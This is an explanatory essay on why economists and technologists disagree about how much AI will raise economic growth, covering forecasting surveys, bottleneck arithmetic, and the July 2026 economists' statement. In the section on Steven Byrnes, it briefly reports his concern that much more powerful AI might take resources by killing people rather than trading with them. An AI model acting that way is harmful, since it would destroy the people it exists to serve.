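### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

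Cunningham had concluded from his collection that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, an economist who shared Amodei's expectations of AI capabilities would forecast similar growth.

Karger and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. Results from a second panel, surveyed in February 2026, fit this pattern. Its members thought rapid progress was more likely than the first group had, but they forecast almost the same growth.

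The 0.3% is easy to misread, however. Economists' probabilities for rapid progress were typically within about 10 percentage points of the average, and they expected rapid progress to raise growth by about one point. Their disagreement about its probability could therefore move their growth forecasts by only about 0.1 points, while their disagreement about its effects moved them by about 0.6 points. If the same economists had believed that rapid progress meant growth of 20%, their disagreement about its probability would have moved their forecasts by about 1.7 points, more than their disagreement about its effects.

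How fast AI will improve hardly affects these economists' forecasts, because they think even very capable AI would not change growth much. Cunningham could still be right about people who think it would change growth a lot. The scenarios were also broad. One economist could read "rapid" as AI slightly better than people and another as AI far beyond them, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and his colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the written answers described fairly similar AI.

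The study weakens a common claim among technologists that economists would agree with them if they took future AI seriously. Economists who were told to assume such AI still forecast 3.5%.

### An explosion in capabilities but not in growth

In the summer of 2026, Charles Jones, the Stanford growth theorist who had modelled the choice between growth and survival, gave the main reason for expecting AI to have modest effects on growth in the medium term. In his article, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he makes this forecast even though he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. His example is software, which makes up about 2% of the economy. If AI made unlimited software free, people would still need the other 98%, and total output would rise by only about 2%.

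This is the bottleneck argument that Benjamin Jones had made to Davidson, and the same kind of formula can show what the dispute is about. If AI makes a share s of the economy free and unlimited, and other goods are fairly poor substitutes (a σ of one half), output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − s). Spread over 15 years, and on top of ordinary growth, this gives:

| Share that becomes free | Output multiplied by | Extra growth a year |
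|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 4.7% |
| 76% | 4.2 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 16.6% |

Using the same formula, an economist who thinks AI will take over half of the economy in 15 years can reach a very different forecast from a technologist who thinks it will take over nine-tenths. The table overstates AI's effect in one respect, because nothing becomes completely free, but it also leaves out machines that build more machines.

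Moll and Imas accept more of the technologists' case than most economists do. They are "extremely bullish" on AI and think the explosion in capabilities has already begun. They say standard growth theory does not rule out growth above 10%, and that a slightly modified version of a model they teach to undergraduates can produce it. But they consider such growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

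They advise thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. If people are twice as rich in 15 years, growth will have averaged 4.7% a year. If they are ten times as rich, it will have averaged 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich as today. Most people who do this will probably choose a lower growth rate than they otherwise would.

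They then list five assumptions that all have to hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, and not shift their money to scarce land or to services they want from other people.
- Someone has to buy the extra output, and companies have to invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
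- AI has to automate research and cause technology itself to improve explosively.

This list of conditions is a little too long, which makes the conclusion look less probable than it should. Erdil and Besiroglu's model, in which the economy keeps building more AI workers, produces explosive growth without any technological progress. Moll and Imas's own classroom model also works mainly by replacing labour with machines. Explosive research would therefore make double-digit growth easier to reach, but it isn't clearly necessary. The first two assumptions matter most, and they correspond to s in the table.

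Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* offers some evidence against the economists on the second assumption. In Epoch's simulation of an economy undergoing automation, bottlenecks slowed growth even less than its researchers had expected, though they warn that the simulation can support only qualitative conclusions. Coey is unconvinced by the leading formal version of the bottleneck argument, a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In that paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100.

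The strongest reply to Moll and Imas is about the speed of adoption. Electrification was slow partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and managers had to learn new methods, neither of which electricity could do for them. AI that can run a company could start new companies that never had the old methods, and these would compete with the companies that were slow to change. Erdil and Besiroglu list rapid automation as one of three main drivers of explosive growth. They consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and judge none of them decisive.

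Economists can answer that a new company still needs buildings, permits, machinery and customers. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes a related point about research, that growth depends more on overcoming the barriers to putting ideas into practice than on having more ideas. This seems right for the next few years but less convincing for 15 years from now, when AI may have spent a decade designing robots and the factories that make them.

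Moll and Imas's arithmetic also allows for faster growth than their baseline suggests. They note that growth would rise gradually, so later years would have to be faster to reach the same level of income. For example, ten years of growth at 2% followed by five at 10.4% would also make people twice as rich. Someone could therefore agree with them about income in 2041 and still expect double-digit growth by the late 2030s.

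They have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet covers only about half of the period they forecast. If growth reached 9% in 2033, they would win even though their baseline would have been badly wrong. Anthropic's own economists reach 15% only in the most extreme of three scenarios for 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that in that scenario AI does nearly all knowledge work and businesses adopt it very quickly. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, and the economy in 2030 is about 8% larger than it would be without AI.

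### Does economics training mislead people about AI?

Moll and Imas suggest that technologists generalise from their immediate surroundings, that some have a motive for optimism, and that others are too impressed by the elegance of growth theory. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had criticised economists instead, arguing that an economics education makes people worse at thinking about future AI. By this he meant machines that could do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. At least two economists agreed with him in the comments.

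Byrnes first objected to the words "labour" and "capital". He argued that economists think of capital as equipment that people use, so they classify AI as capital, although a machine that can found a company behaves more like a worker. Growiec, whose paper on AI risk many editors had rejected unread, was enthusiastic. He had proposed replacing the two categories with "hardware", which does physical work, and "software", which processes information. Both categories include people and machines. A less friendly commenter said that economists already had the idea of human capital and that Byrnes was attacking a crude version of their subject. Another pointed out that Cowen, whom Byrnes had criticised, had written that AI was partly like more labour, partly like more capital and partly like better technology.

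Byrnes also thought that economists wrongly expect every market to reach a stable equilibrium. In the long run, a larger population does not lower wages much, because people keep finding useful things to do. Making more of a manufactured good usually lowers the cost of each unit. He argued that AI workers would have both properties, so each new one would make the next cheaper to build without reducing what it could earn, and people would keep building more. One commenter objected that a market can be in equilibrium at every moment while growing quickly, and that shortages of chips and electricity could raise costs. Byrnes replied that AI could design around shortages, since a human brain runs on little more than sugar, water and oxygen. The commenter agreed that this was possible but expected it to take time.

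Economic theory accounts for this loop better than Byrnes suggests. Byrnes describes much the same loop as Davidson, and standard growth models can produce it, as Moll and Imas say. If economists neglect the loop, they are failing to apply what they know rather than having learned the wrong thing.

Byrnes's third point was that output is a poor measure of how much the world changes. Philip Trammell, an economist who helped write the March forecasting study, supports this point. He explains that growth in real consumption is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose the quantity of one good doubles every year, its price falls fast enough to keep it at 2% of spending, and nothing else changes. Real consumption then grows only 2% a year. After ten years people have about a thousand times as much of that good, but measured consumption is only 22%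 higher. Trammell thinks that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in measured output, or the reverse. The commenter who had defended market equilibrium expected that AI able to transform many industries would show up in the figures.

If Byrnes and Trammell are right, an economist's forecast of 3.5% growth could be correct and still be weak evidence of whether an intelligence explosion had happened. Technologists who predict 30% growth would also have chosen a poor way to express what they expect.

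Byrnes's last point was that economists study trade but overlook theft. Introductory courses teach that both sides gain from trade, but a group that is much stronger than its neighbours may gain more by killing them and taking what they have. Byrnes is very pessimistic about whether advanced AI would choose to trade. One commenter replied that economists ignore this danger because they do not expect AI to become capable of it, not because they confuse AI with ordinary machinery. Byrnes said he had no quarrel with economists who state that expectation openly, but he objected when they built it into their work without saying so. His example was Acemoglu's estimate, which assumes that no fundamentally better kind of AI will arrive within ten years. He added that economists who make this assumption are taking a side in a technical dispute among AI researchers, outside their own field.

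That criticism of Acemoglu is fair, but Byrnes offered little evidence that economics training is to blame. He relied on a handful of posts by economists and his own conversations. One commenter said that doubt about superintelligence in the next decade was the mainstream view in nearly every academic field, and that a growing number of economists were studying very powerful AI. Another commenter, an economist, reported that colleagues understood the consequences of such AI less well than random people did. Byrnes conceded that other professions have similar blind spots, and regretted writing that economics made people "dumber".

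The March study allows a rough test. If economics courses caused the scepticism, people who had never taken one should forecast much faster growth in the rapid scenario. The public's median forecast for the late 2040s was 4.5%, against 3.5% for economists. Byrnes would predict a difference in this direction, but it is tiny compared with the gap between either figure and 30%. Both groups saw the same historical data while answering, which may have brought their forecasts closer together. Still, most of the scepticism seems to come from something that people without economics training share, perhaps a lifetime in an economy that has never grown much faster than this.

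### The statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The signatories included Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, as well as staff of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

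The four-sentence statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could cause a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. It says large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards are both possible, and calls for research, incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. It gives no probabilities or growth rates, proposes no particular policy, and does not mention AI that improves itself.

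Because the statement uses "may" and "could", an economist can consistently sign it while giving rapid progress a 14% chance and a great transformation a much smaller one, and while thinking that technologists' growth forecasts are far too high. Acemoglu signed two years after his estimate of 0.07 points a year. He said he was glad that others agreed on the need to redirect AI, because he thinks the pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work.

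The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution dismissed the statement. On X, he objected to its call for policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing" and said he was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. He disagreed with the proposed remedy but agreed that AI might have big effects and could carry risks, which covers most of the statement's claims about AI itself.

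For an outsider who had predicted great changes from AI since 2008, the statement is a real endorsement of a weak claim. It is now much harder to say that serious economists dismiss the subject. The statement does not support the claim that growth will reach 30% or that a takeoff will last weeks, and its organisers do not pretend that it does. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog, and UVA Darden (2026), the business school whose staff include Korinek, called the statement one contribution to an unsettled debate about pace and scale. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time, so readers who discount the views of AI companies may want to discount his a little too.

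In a Financial Times survey that autumn, 54% of 94 economists thought many or nearly all of the G20 countries would see important gains from AI within a decade, according to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, a translation of the newspaper's report. Most did not expect a large or lasting rise in unemployment. They compared AI to electricity and computers, whose benefits spread far beyond the countries that developed them. The report calls these findings surprisingly optimistic. But the World Bank expects global productivity to grow by only about 0.8% a year this decade, so gains that economists call important could still be small compared with those in Cunningham's collection.

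### Whose expertise applies

The two sides no longer divide neatly by profession. In November 2026 three AI researchers, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), argued for slow economic change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress does. They chart views of AI on two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and the other for taking the bottlenecks seriously. They say many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second. They want to score high on both, and are founding an organisation to collect evidence on self-improving AI, how quickly people adopt AI and what slows its effects.

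Their position is close to Moll and Imas's, although they started from computer science. Korinek and Cunningham are economists, but they take very fast change more seriously than many computer scientists do. A layperson who decides to trust economists or AI researchers on this question therefore still has to decide which ones.

O'Neill and his colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI) will require entirely new economic theory. They recommend their own school, post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing growth. But some existing economics would still be useful even in an economy unlike any in the data. O'Neill and his colleagues also say forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. The March study counts against this explanation, since economists who assumed very capable AI still forecast ordinary growth.

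Some of what economists know would remain true after almost any change in technology. For example, if people spend 2% of their income on something, making it abundant will add little to measured growth, whether people or machines produce it. This is arithmetic, and economists are right to correct technologists who ignore it.

Economists have good data on how spending changes as income doubles, but none on what people would buy if they were a hundred times richer. People that rich may spend mostly on live music and handmade suits, as Clancy and Vollrath supposed, or they may prefer new things that machines can make.

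The economists in the March study most often cited the delays in adopting electricity and computers. That evidence is the least reliable guide to how quickly AI will be adopted, because people ran the companies in every recorded case, and AI able to manage a business would change that. AI researchers can't supply the missing evidence, since an AI that can run a company in a test may not be able to win customers and permits. Economists could begin to collect it by measuring whether companies founded around AI grow faster than their older competitors, and whether those competitors then adopt AI more quickly.

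Growth figures for 2025 to 2029 will not do much to settle the disagreement. The economists' forecast range for that period was 1% to 4% overall and 1.2% to 5.5% with rapid AI progress. Growth of 3% would fit both ranges, so both sides could see no reason to change their minds.
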